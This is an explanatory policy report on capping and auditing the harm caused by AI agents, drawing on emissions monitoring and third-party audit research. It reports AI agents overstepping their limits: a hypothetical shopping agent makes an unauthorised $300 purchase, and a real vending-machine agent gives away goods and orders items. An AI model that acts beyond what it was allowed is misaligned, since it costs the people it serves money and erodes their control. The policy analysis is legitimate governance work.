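# Monitoring, reporting and verifying the harms caused by deployed AI agents

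## What a harm budget for AI agents is and what it would have to measure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as browsing the web, running code or making payments, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software, handle business tasks and do people's shopping. When an agent goes wrong, it can cost somebody money, expose private data or break a service that others depend on. A harm budget is a proposed cap on the total harm that a defined group of agents may cause in a set period, such as a year. The group could be one company's agents or all the agents in a sector. A regulator would set the cap and penalise whoever exceeded it.

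No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a harm budget for AI agents as of early December 2026. Existing tools are older ones, such as agency fines and court-awarded damages, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes. Both apply case by case, whereas a budget would total the harm across cases, including losses too small for anyone to sue over.

### One unauthorised purchase

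Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to compare headphone prices and report back. The agent instead buys a $300 pair with her stored card, and the seller refuses a refund. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the company that built the shopping service on that model and runs it is the deployer. One company can be both.

The purchase is an incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm. If the card issuer had declined the payment, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". Its definition starts with deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. US federal guidance of October 2026 adds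 the control incident, in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's limits, even if no outsider is harmed.

Counting harms also depends on exposure and attribution. Exposure is the amount of activity during which harm could occur, which for this agent is the number of shopping tasks it runs. Forty unauthorised purchases cost customers the same whether the agent ran a thousand tasks or a million, but the rate is a thousand times higher in the first case. Attribution means establishing which agent, and which company behind it, caused a harm.

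*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The sums are trivial, as Gardhouse and her co-authors say. One reason to keep a running total of such losses is that nobody would go to court over them.

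### The budget as a formula

Number the harms in which a company's agents had a part during the period, and call a typical one *i*. Write *wᵢ* for its severity weight, the number that converts that harm into the budget's common unit. Write *sᵢ* for the share of it that the regulator attributes to the company, between 0 and 1. If the cap is *B*, the company complies when

Σᵢ (*wᵢ* × *sᵢ*) ≤ *B*

In an example with invented figures, the unit is a dollar of loss, so the headphones have a weight of 300. The regulator assigns 70% of the harm to the deployer, which let the agent use a stored card without a confirmation step, and 30% to the developer, whose model disregarded an instruction to report back first. This adds 210 to the deployer's account and 90 to the developer's. An annual cap of 100,000 would allow the deployer 476 such purchases.

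If only one customer in four notices the charge and complains, the deployer's agents can make about 1,900 unauthorised purchases before the recorded total reaches the cap. By then, the deployer's share of the real harm is about $400,000. The formula doesn't correct for unreported harm, so a company can stay under its cap either by causing less harm or by letting less of it be discovered, and concealment may cost less.

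The formula also doesn't account for exposure, meaning how much work a deployer's agents do. A deployer that doubles its business with equally safe agents roughly doubles its harm and may exceed its cap. A regulator who thought that unfair could limit harm per thousand tasks instead, but total harm would then grow with the industry, which a budget is meant to prevent.

### Six requirements

The formula needs a unit for the weights and a boundary that settles which agents and which harms count. Harms have to be detected before they can be listed, and the shares depend on attribution. The company holds most of the figures, so it needs a duty to report them. Because it pays a penalty if its total is too high, someone independent has to check the sum. In emissions trading, this process is called monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV).

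Choosing a unit is easy in the headphones case because the harm is already in money, but most harms are not. *AgentDoG* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, lists unauthorised transactions under financial harm and has separate headings for privacy, physical, reputational and societal harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reject any common unit across such headings, arguing that no defensible exchange rate exists. They would record each kind of harm as a separate entry in a vector. A regulator who agreed with them would need several caps and would have no way to judge whether a leak of medical records outweighs the financial harm from a thousand cases like the headphones one.

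The reply is that governments already make such trade-offs, but badly. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, cites estimates that US workplace safety rules cost from about $100,000 per life saved, for the logging and electrical standards, to $78 billion, for the formaldehyde standard. Severity weights would at least make the exchange rate explicit, so that people could dispute it. That seems a decent reason to use them, though it does not make any particular weight correct.

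The boundary raises the question of whose losses count. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to an agent's owner as a sequence of actions that leaves the owner worse off, where at least one of the actions helped cause the change. The owner deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for it. The vending machine's losses fell on the business that ran it, so a budget meant to protect outsiders would not count them. The headphones case is harder to classify because the deployer put the agent to work but the customer supplied the card, so the role that the definition gives to a single owner is split between two parties.

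Deciding which agents the budget covers is no simpler. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" for any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This includes driverless cars, drones and the copies an agent makes of itself. A budget this broad would have to weigh the harm from a car crash against the harm from a card charge.

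Some harms may belong outside any budget. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxing discrimination or loss of privacy may be wrong in principle, because putting a price on a violation implies that some amount of it is acceptable. A cap above zero has the same implication. Irreversible harm may need to be excluded for a different reason. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting or reversing harm cannot substitute for preventing it, assuming that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A company can make up for January's unauthorised purchases by refunding customers and being careful in February, but it cannot make up for a death that way. For both kinds of harm, a prohibition looks better than a budget, which suits damage that is frequent and repairable.

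Harms vary just as widely in how easy they are to detect. The customer will probably see the $300 on her card statement. Faivre and Cen review the main harms of AI and explain why each is hard to measure. Privacy loss often stays latent until someone exposes or misuses the data. Individual cases of discrimination are hard to observe or to link to a particular system, and the damage from misinformation is too diffuse to trace to particular outputs. If a budget covered all of these, the easily noticed harms would dominate the recorded total, whatever their real share.

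Attribution fails at an even more basic level. The headphone seller sees a valid payment from a real customer's card and may never learn that an agent made it. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that different companies may control the model, the system around it and its day-to-day use, and that these companies know different things. The 70/30 split in the example assumed that a regulator could see all of this information.

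The deployer is usually the only party with records of both what the customer asked for and what the agent did, while outsiders know only their own losses. If deployers had no duty to report, the regulator would have to rely on complaints. Their reports would also need to be checked, because otherwise the regulator would be relying on figures calculated by the company that would have to pay for the harm.

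### Proposals that cap or price something else

Several writers have proposed market-style limits on AI, and most avoid these difficulties by limiting something easier to count. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the computation used in high-stakes training runs. Developers would hold permits in units of computation and could trade them. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For illustration, a run of 100 units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

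Christoph favors counting computation for a practical reason: cloud providers already meter it, log it and bill for it by the hour of chip time. In the formula, every unit has the same weight, the company that rents the chips accounts for all of its own use, and metering detects that use. But as Christoph concedes, "compute is not harm". The customer would lose the same $300 whether the model behind the agent took a large training run or a small one, and a deployer that trains nothing would need no permits. The multiplier adjusts for risk, but it depends on evaluators' judgement, which counting computation was supposed to avoid.

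Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit inference, the computation a model uses when it answers or acts, and leave training alone. Each company would receive a free annual allowance:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

Here *O* is the company's output of operations, *B* is a benchmark for watts per operation (not the harm cap above) and *C* is an adjustment factor. Companies could sell spare allowances or bank them for later years. In the model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computation, *a* per operation. Without the scheme, it chooses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly performance improves. A permit price *b* changes this to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The size of the allowance does not affect this result, because the model takes the permit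 price as given.

The scheme is meant to improve energy efficiency, lower emissions and give small companies better access, and it would not limit harm by agents. It does show how harm can rise while an input stays within its limit. A company that halves its watts per operation can run twice as many operations on the same allowance. It could use them to run twice as many shopping tasks, and if its agents were no more careful, they would make twice as many unauthorised purchases while the company complied in full.

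*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) comes closer to regulating behaviour by proposing legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into their systems. A low enough ceiling would stop the shopping agent from paying for anything, including purchases that customers wanted. It would still limit a property of the system without measuring the damage the system causes.

A tax puts a price on an activity but doesn't cap it. Faivre and Cen survey possible tax bases, including electricity, tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), purchases of computing time and profits. Ideally, a corrective tax equals the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on others. They write that policymakers tend to tax proxies because the harms of AI are often intangible. A tax on a proxy can be badly wrong even when the proxy is measured accurately. For example, a gallon of cooling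 water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. They also find it hard to identify who owes the tax, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may or may not count as a developer. A token tax would collect about the same amount whether or not an agent's purchase was authorised.

The proposal closest in form to a harm budget is *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a page on the Delegation Risk Framework website. It describes a system-wide cap that is allocated to sectors, then organisations, then individual AI systems, with trading, outside audits and a limit that tightens over time. Its main author, Ozzie Gooen, wrote it with substantial help from Claude, and the site's *About This Site* page calls the work exploratory and its numbers illustrative. The cap applies to the probability of each harm times the damage it would do, added up over all possible harms,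 as the page *Risk Formalization* explains.

Delegation risk is expected harm, whereas a harm budget counts harm that has happened. If the shopping agent has a one in a thousand chance per task of wasting $300, its delegation risk is 30 cents a task, or $30,000 over 100,000 tasks, before any customer has lost anything. An expected-harm budget therefore allows early action and can cover disasters that have never occurred. But someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the company may be the only one with the data to do it. The Delegation Risk Framework says that carbon is easier, since sensors can measure emissions, while risk calls for expert judgement and could be attributed to the developer, the deployer or the user.

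### Why trading stayed in environmental law

Christoph, Bornstein and Bedi, and Gooen all borrow from environmental law, where trading under a cap is routine. Weisbach asks why such trading is so rare elsewhere. His example of success is carbon dioxide, which meets five conditions. It mixes evenly in the air, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Governments can measure it. The cost of cutting it varies between companies, which makes trade worthwhile. The market is large enough for buyers and sellers to find each other, and few people object to the trading on moral grounds.

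The US sulphur dioxide market, which Congress created in 1990, helped to cut emissions to about half their 1980 level at a lower cost than expected. Weisbach gives accurate monitoring as a key reason. By contrast, wetlands markets usually trade in acres because a wetland's benefits to its surroundings are hard to measure, and researchers Weisbach cites think real losses have followed. Simply counting agent incidents would have the same fault, because a $3 mistake and a $30,000 mistake would count equally.

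Weisbach finds that outside environmental law, the stakes are often too small to justify the cost of running a market. In other cases, the harm is hard to measure or concentrates in "hot spots", trading undermines the reason for regulating, or the only obstacle is inertia. Hot spots would be a real danger with agents. If deployers could trade harm allowances, a careless company could buy them from careful ones, and the extra losses would fall on its own customers. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the cap and forbidding trading, but the harm would still be hard to measure.

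The closest thing to a harm budget in Weisbach's article is safety trading at work. US rules prescribe details such as the spacing of ladder rungs (ten to fourteen inches), and inspectors reach about 1% of employers a year. Weisbach imagines giving each employer a limit on expected injuries, letting it choose how to meet the limit, and allowing safer employers to sell credits. His main worry is that workers may not know how dangerous their employer is, which is much of the reason for regulating workplaces. Customers know even less about a shopping agent. He also notes that bad weather can raise car deaths in a year when manufacturers have done nothing differently. Similarly, the harms counted against a deployer could rise because fraudsters have learned to trick shopping agents, even if the deployer has changed nothing.

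Weisbach still thinks safety trading is promising, partly because employers already have to report injuries, and counting injuries is easier than inspecting ladders. With AI agents, counting harms is currently harder than inspecting the agents. A regulator can test directly whether a shopping agent asks before it pays, but to hold the agent's company to a harm budget, the regulator would have to find out how many customers paid for things they never ordered.

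## How power plants and factories measure and report their emissions

Governments have capped industrial pollution since the 1990s, so emissions accounting is the most developed form of MRV. In the US sulphur dioxide programme, plants measure the gas in their chimneys. In the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which caps greenhouse gases from power plants, factories and aircraft, most plants calculate emissions from the fuel they burn. Both programmes use allowances, each of which permits one ton of emissions. After each year, a plant must hand back (surrender) to the government one allowance for every ton it emitted.

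### Measuring sulphur dioxide in the chimney

A typical US coal plant uses continuous emissions monitoring. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas, and another measures how fast the gas flows. The plant's software averages both readings over each hour and converts them into a mass. J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the federal conversion rules, gives the terms of the formula:

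*E* = *K* × *C* × *Q*

Here *E* is pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour, *C* is the average concentration in parts per million (ppm) and *Q* is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. The constant *K*, 1.660 × 10⁻⁷, converts between the units.

Suppose the gas contains 200 ppm and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour. Then *E* is 1.660 × 10⁻⁷ × 200 × 60,000,000, or 1,992 pounds an hour. A US ton is 2,000 pounds, so the plant uses up about one allowance in that hour. To get a quarterly total, the plant multiplies each hourly rate by the fraction of the hour it ran, adds up the results and divides by 2,000. If it ran for 2,000 hours like this one, it would report 1,992 tons.

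Operators have to keep testing the instruments. Every day they feed the analyser gas of known concentration. If the reading is off by more than 5% of the instrument's range, its data normally don't count until they fix the problem. Every quarter they repeat the check at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, a test crew measures the chimney gas at least nine times with separate equipment and compares the results with those from the plant's own monitor. The monitor normally fails if its relative error, which includes a margin for scatter between runs, is above 10%. If the error is 7.5% or less, the plant can wait a year for the next test instead of six months.

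If the monitor reads systematically low against the test crew's equipment, the operator has to multiply later readings by a correction factor, but there is no matching reduction if it reads high. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists this bias adjustment and the treatment of monitors that have failed a test in § 75.24. Hours after a failed test count as missing data, even if the instrument was still producing numbers.

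### What a broken monitor costs

When a plant is missing hours of monitoring data, its operators have to fill them in, because a blank would count as zero emissions. They use a schedule in eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The substitute value depends on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability, the share of operating hours for which it has produced valid data.

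Suppose the analyser at the example plant fails for 30 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The readings just before and after the gap average 200 ppm. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 260 ppm, the 95th was 300 and the maximum was 420. The highest concentration the plant's fuel could produce is 1,500 ppm. If the true concentration stayed at 200 ppm, the plant emitted 29.9 tons during the gap. It would have to report more than that in every case:

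| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour | Concentration | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 260 ppm | 38.8 |
| 90% to below 95% | 95th percentile of those hours | 300 ppm | 44.8 |
| 80% to below 90% | Maximum of those hours | 420 ppm | 62.7 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 1,500 ppm | 224.1 |

In the top two bands, the operator uses the average of the hours before and after the gap if that is higher. That average is also the standard value for short gaps, up to 24 hours in the top band and up to 8 in the next. The rules therefore don't deliberately overstate emissions during short failures of a reliable monitor. An operator could abuse this by switching the monitor off during a few hours of high emissions, but each lost hour lowers the monitor's availability and moves it closer to the harsher bands.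 If a new monitor has no earlier readings, the operator starts from the maximum potential concentration, which is the worst-case value in the eCFR.

If the operator of a plant with pollution controls, such as scrubbers, can show that the controls were working during the gap, it can use lower values based on the plant's record with the controls running. The burden of proof is on the operator, which seems right, since it has the maintenance records.

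The cost of a monitoring failure depends on the price of an allowance. At an invented price of $200, the 194 excess tons in the bottom row would cost the plant about $39,000. But by the early 2010s, the price in the government's annual auctions had fallen below a dollar, after other regulations pushed emissions well under the cap. At 50 cents, the same failure would cost $97. A deliberately high default is a deterrent only if the cap is tight enough to make allowances scarce.

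Operators send their hourly records to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. The agency runs electronic checks on the data and can audit the plant, so unlike the EU system, the programme doesn't depend on a private verifier approving an annual total.

### A coal plant's year in the EU system

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) contains the EU's rules for measuring emissions as they stood in January 2025. The EU amended them again in May 2025, according to the legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

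Each plant starts the year with a monitoring plan that the national regulator has approved. The plan lists every fuel and source of emissions, the location and uncertainty of each measuring instrument, the formulas the operator will use, and the positions responsible for the data. The operator submits it with an assessment of where errors could enter the data and how it will catch them. Monitoring covers start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, so the operator can't leave out emissions from those periods as unrepresentative.

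The operator needs fresh approval for significant changes, such as a new fuel or a less accurate method. If it isn't sure whether a change is significant, it has to run the old and new methods in parallel and keep both sets of results.

Suppose the plant burns only bituminous coal. It can meter the coal continuously or work out the quantity from deliveries and stocks. If it starts the year with 150,000 tonnes in the yard, receives 1,020,000 and ends with 170,000, it has burned 1,000,000 tonnes. The calculation is then:

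Emissions = fuel × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The EU's standard values for this type of coal are 25.8 terajoules of energy per thousand tonnes and 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. The oxidation factor, the share of the carbon that burns, is 1 by default. A million tonnes of coal contains 25,800 terajoules, so the plant emits 25,800 × 94.6 × 1, or 2,440,680 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

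Coal varies, though, and a plant this size normally has to analyse its own. Suppose the laboratory finds 25.1 terajoules per thousand tonnes and 95.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. The total falls by about 2%, to 2,389,520 tonnes, a difference worth €4.1 million at €80 an allowance. The default oxidation factor also tends to overstate emissions. If 1% of the carbon ends up unburned in the ash, the operator can claim the reduction only by measuring it.

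### How accurate the figures have to be

The European Commission sets several levels of accuracy, called tiers. For the quantity of coal, the permitted uncertainty runs from ±7.5% in tier 1 to ±1.5% in tier 4, expressed as a 95% confidence interval over the whole year. Plants that emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year can use tier 1 for coal. Bigger plants are supposed to use the highest tier, but they have some leeway if they can show that doing so is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

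The looser standard for small plants adds little error to the overall total. An error of ±7.5% on 50,000 tonnes is 3,750 tonnes, while ±1.5% at the example plant is about 36,600 tonnes. Within a plant, too, the strict requirements apply to the fuels that produce most of the emissions. The example plant could estimate small sources, such as diesel for a backup generator, as long as they total less than 20,000 tonnes and the estimates are conservative. Under these rules, an estimate is conservative if its assumptions ensure that the operator doesn't underestimate its annual emissions.

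The regulator uses a formula to decide whether better measurement would be too expensive. It multiplies the improvement in uncertainty by the average annual emissions from the fuel, and then by €80 per tonne. Suppose the example plant measures its coal to ±2.5% and could reach ±1.5%. One percent of its 2,440,680 tonnes of annual emissions from coal is 24,407 tonnes, so the improvement is worth about €1.95 million a year. The operator can refuse new equipment only if it would cost more than that. For a plant emitting 50,000 tonnes, going from ±7.5% to ±5% is worth €100,000 a year. Whatever the result, an operator can't call improvements unreasonable unless they cost more than €4,000 a year, or €1,000 for the smallest emitters.

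When data are missing, the operator has to fill the gap with conservative substitute values, using a method the regulator has approved. This is less mechanical than the US schedule and can suit an unusual plant better, but it leaves the operator and the regulator more to negotiate.

### The verifier, the deadline and the penalty

The operator must have its annual report verified and submitted by 31 March of the following year. A private firm accredited by a national body verifies the report. The operator chooses and pays the firm, which creates a conflict of interest.

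Some checks compare records from different sources. The operator has to compare its coal purchases with its stocks and consumption, and its laboratory results with standard values. A plant that measures carbon dioxide in the chimney also has to check the result against a calculation based on its fuel. Someone who had no part in producing a figure normally has to confirm it. The operator keeps the records for at least ten years, in enough detail for the verifier and the regulator to reproduce the total.

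The verifier looks for misstatements, which are omissions, misrepresentations or errors in the reported data. The definition in EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, excludes measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. The verifier adds up the misstatements and compares the total with a materiality threshold, the size of error above which it must refuse to approve the report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the threshold at 5% of reported emissions for plants emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger plants. At the example plant, the 2% threshold is about 48,800 tonnes. A smaller error can also be material if it could change how the regulator treats the report.

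An operator might be tempted to under-report its emissions by just less than the threshold, since 48,800 tonnes is worth €3.9 million at €80 a tonne. The rules partly prevent this. If the verifier finds errors below the threshold that the operator hasn't corrected, the regulator must assess them and can replace the operator's figure with a conservative estimate. The regulator must also make a conservative estimate if the report is late, unverified or in breach of the rules, so withholding a report is unlikely to lower the total.

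By 30 September, the operator must surrender one allowance for each tonne. The penalty for a shortfall is €100 a tonne, which the EU has raised with inflation since 2013, and an operator that pays it must still surrender the missing allowances. If the example plant were 10,000 allowances short, it would owe a penalty of at least €1 million, and the missing allowances would cost another €800,000 at €80 each. Without this second obligation, the penalty would set a maximum price for polluting, and companies could pay it to emit more than the cap allows.

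### The cap that came before the measurements

When EU emissions trading started, national governments had estimates of their countries' emissions but no verified totals for most individual plants. For the first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, they decided how many allowances to issue and gave nearly all of them away. They relied heavily on figures from the companies and on forecasts of growth. This gave companies a reason to estimate high, since a plant with higher past or expected emissions could ask for more free allowances.

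Traders had no verified figures either. By April 2006, they were paying about €30 for an allowance because they assumed allowances would be scarce. Late that month, several countries' first verified results for 2005 came in lower than expected, and the price fell by more than half in about two weeks. The Commission published the full results in May. Plants had emitted roughly 2.0 billion tonnes and received about 2.1 billion allowances, a surplus of around 4%. Companies couldn't carry spare allowances over into the second trading period, and during 2007 the price fell almost to zero.

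The surplus probably arose in large part because governments issued too many allowances, but companies may also have cut their emissions, since the high allowance price in 2005 gave them a reason to. Without a verified baseline from before 2005, nobody could separate the two effects with much confidence. The surplus also wasn't universal, since British plants as a group emitted more than their allocation.

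In the system's defence, verification exposed the loose cap in the first audited year. The Commission then used the 2005 figures to cut many of the caps that governments proposed for 2008 to 2012. If companies had gone on reporting unverified estimates, the error could have lasted much longer.

The EU has since made more companies measure their climate impact before they need allowances for it. Since January 2025, airlines have had to monitor the warming effects of their flights beyond those of carbon dioxide, but they don't yet have to surrender allowances for them. Suppliers of fuels for buildings and road transport, which have a separate trading system, had to report their 2024 emissions years before they would need any allowances.

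A regulator setting a harm budget for agents would face the 2005 problem in a worse form. Suppose it bases the headphone deployer's cap on complaints, which come from one affected customer in four, and the deployer then installs monitoring that detects three in four. The deployer's recorded harm triples and exceeds the cap, even though its agents behave exactly as before. A baseline would have to fix the detection method as well as the amount of harm, much as the EU requires plants to use consistent methods from year to year. The regulator could reasonably allow a year or two of reporting without penalties to establish that baseline.

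### What would carry over to agents

Emissions accounting meets all six requirements for a harm budget reasonably well, but physics makes this much easier. The unit is the clearest example, since the regulator can count tonnes without measuring the damage itself. The aviation rules also cover damage that isn't uniform. A flight's other warming effects, such as those from the clouds that form behind it, depend on the weather and the route. Airlines use a model to convert these effects into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they must report three figures for every flight, calculated over 20, 50 and 100 years. Harm from agents also depends on circumstances, since losing $300 is worse for some customers than for others, but there is no equivalent of the tonne for measuring it.

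It is easy to define which emissions a power plant must count and who is responsible for them, because the plant stays on a known site with a known operator. This is harder for AI agents, because a deployer can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening. The approved monitoring plan could still carry over. A deployer's plan could list its agents, the tools and payment methods they can use, the records the deployer keeps and how it looks for harm. Giving a shopping agent access to stored cards would then be a significant change that needed approval. Routine software updates would be harder to handle, because approving each one could take longer than the update stayed in use. Running the old and new detection methods side by side for a while, as EU plants do in cases of doubt, would at least show whether a change in recorded harm was real.

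Another way to deal with a moving source is to regulate a company further up the supply chain. In the EU's system for road fuel, the supplier reports on behalf of millions of drivers. This works because a litre of diesel releases much the same carbon dioxide in any engine. The harm from an AI model depends heavily on what each deployer lets it do, so the developer of a widely used model could report how much it is used but would know much less about the damage.

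The comparison is least encouraging when it comes to detecting underreporting. A plant that underreports its coal use has to reconcile the figure with its supplier's invoices. But a verifier checking whether a deployer has left out unauthorised purchases may have no outside record to use, because the card company's records show only valid payments. This also weakens the materiality threshold, since a verifier can judge whether omissions exceed 5% of the total only if it can find them, for example by testing a sample of tasks.

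The emissions rules do cover one kind of damage that can go unnoticed for months, carbon dioxide leaking from underground storage. When an operator finds a leak, it has to assume that gas had been escaping at the rate measured on the first day of monitoring ever since the last date without a reported leak, unless it can prove a later start or began injecting gas later. If the site had no reported leak on 1 April and leaks 50 tonnes a day when monitoring starts on 1 July, the operator adds 4,550 tonnes for the 91 days in between. If the measurement uncertainty is above 7.5%, the operator also increases its figure by the excess, so it reports a leak of 10,000 tonnes measured to ±20% as 11,250 tonnes.

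Both rules would suit agents well. If a deployer found in July that its shopping agent had been ignoring instructions not to buy, it would have to count the harm from the date of the last test the agent passed, so frequent testing would save it money. The surcharge would also reward deployers that could say precisely how much harm their agents had caused.

The US rule for missing data could work similarly for AI agents. Suppose a deployer's agents run 10,000 tasks a day and make four unauthorised purchases on a typical day, and nine on a day at the 95th percentile. If the deployer lost three days of records, it would report 27 purchases instead of 12. At $300 each, that is $8,100 of harm instead of $3,600. The harshest band, which assumes the worst case, is harder to copy because nothing limits what an agent can do in the way that chemistry limits how much sulphur dioxide a given coal can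 produce. A deployer could create a limit, for instance by having the payment company block anything over $500 per task. The worst case would then be $5 million a day, which is far too high as an estimate but finite, and the deployer could lower it by tightening the limit. It's hard to see what the limit would be for leaked medical records.

Accuracy tiers would also work for AI deployers, but sorting them by the number of tasks their agents run would be safer than sorting them by recorded harm. The EU sorts plants by their verified emissions, and doing the same with recorded harm would put the deployers that detect the least in the most lenient tier. The cost test could also apply to deployers, because it needs only an estimate of the improvement in accuracy and a price for each unit of harm, and the penalty could serve as that price.

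Calculating emissions from fuel depends on a stable emission factor, and the harms caused by AI agents have no equivalent. Bituminous coal will still release about 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule next year, because its chemistry won't change. In the missing-records example, the agents cause about 12 cents of harm per task, but that figure could double after a model update or after fraudsters found a new way to trick the agents. The deployer would have to measure it again each time, so a regulator couldn't just multiply it by the number of tasks and skip the counting.

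## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor

EU plants choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier that reports bad news risks losing a client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how such an arrangement can affect audits.

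### The ordinary audit in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a private audit firm, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The team samples the wastewater and chimney gas and reports to both the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

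The safeguards were strict on paper. Each team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify a firm for an inaccurate report and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

Auditors appeared to be skipping the work, judging by their prices. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and reviewed them only briefly. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed them up, but they lost the case.

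### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't replace that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant then repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. They came unannounced and sampled the same pollutants at the same points.

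In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They scored each pollutant as follows:

*d* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

For sulphur dioxide, the standard deviation was 108 parts per million and the legal limit was 40. An auditor who wrote down 36 where the college found 90 would score −0.5 and pass a plant that was over the limit. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

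To measure the true pollution levels at the ordinary plants as well, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of them near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, a final survey took 2,953 pollution samples at 408 plants across both groups.

### How often auditors misreported

Auditors at the ordinary plants reported far more readings within the legal limit than the colleges found:

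| Share of readings within the limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. It also removed nearly 70% of the average understatement of pollution levels.

The ordinary auditors often reported false readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the reform, auditors still put 39% of readings in the range, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so some false reporting continued.

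A regulator could look for the same pattern in a harm budget. If many deployers reported totals just below their caps, the regulator would have a reason to check them. The pattern wouldn't prove misreporting, because a company can honestly aim to finish just under its cap, though in Gujarat the repeat measurements ruled out that explanation.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other system. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and didn't work only by attracting more honest ones.

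### How far plants cut their pollution

In the final survey, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the ordinary ones. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference for air pollution was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall result comes from a few extremely dirty ordinary plants, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

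The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they were the most likely to be penalized if an audit reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. If a harm budget had only token penalties for small overruns, deployers slightly above their caps would probably change little, however good the audits were.

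### Which parts of the reform deserve the credit

Every plant in the reformed system got all the reforms at once, so random assignment of plants can only show that they worked in combination. Duflo and colleagues expected the reforms to depend on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If someone checked them but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor assigned at random couldn't do the work properly for a fee that didn't cover the cost of doing it.

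The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and surprise repeat measurements. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary ones. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at ordinary plants after one of their clients had a surprise repeat measurement.

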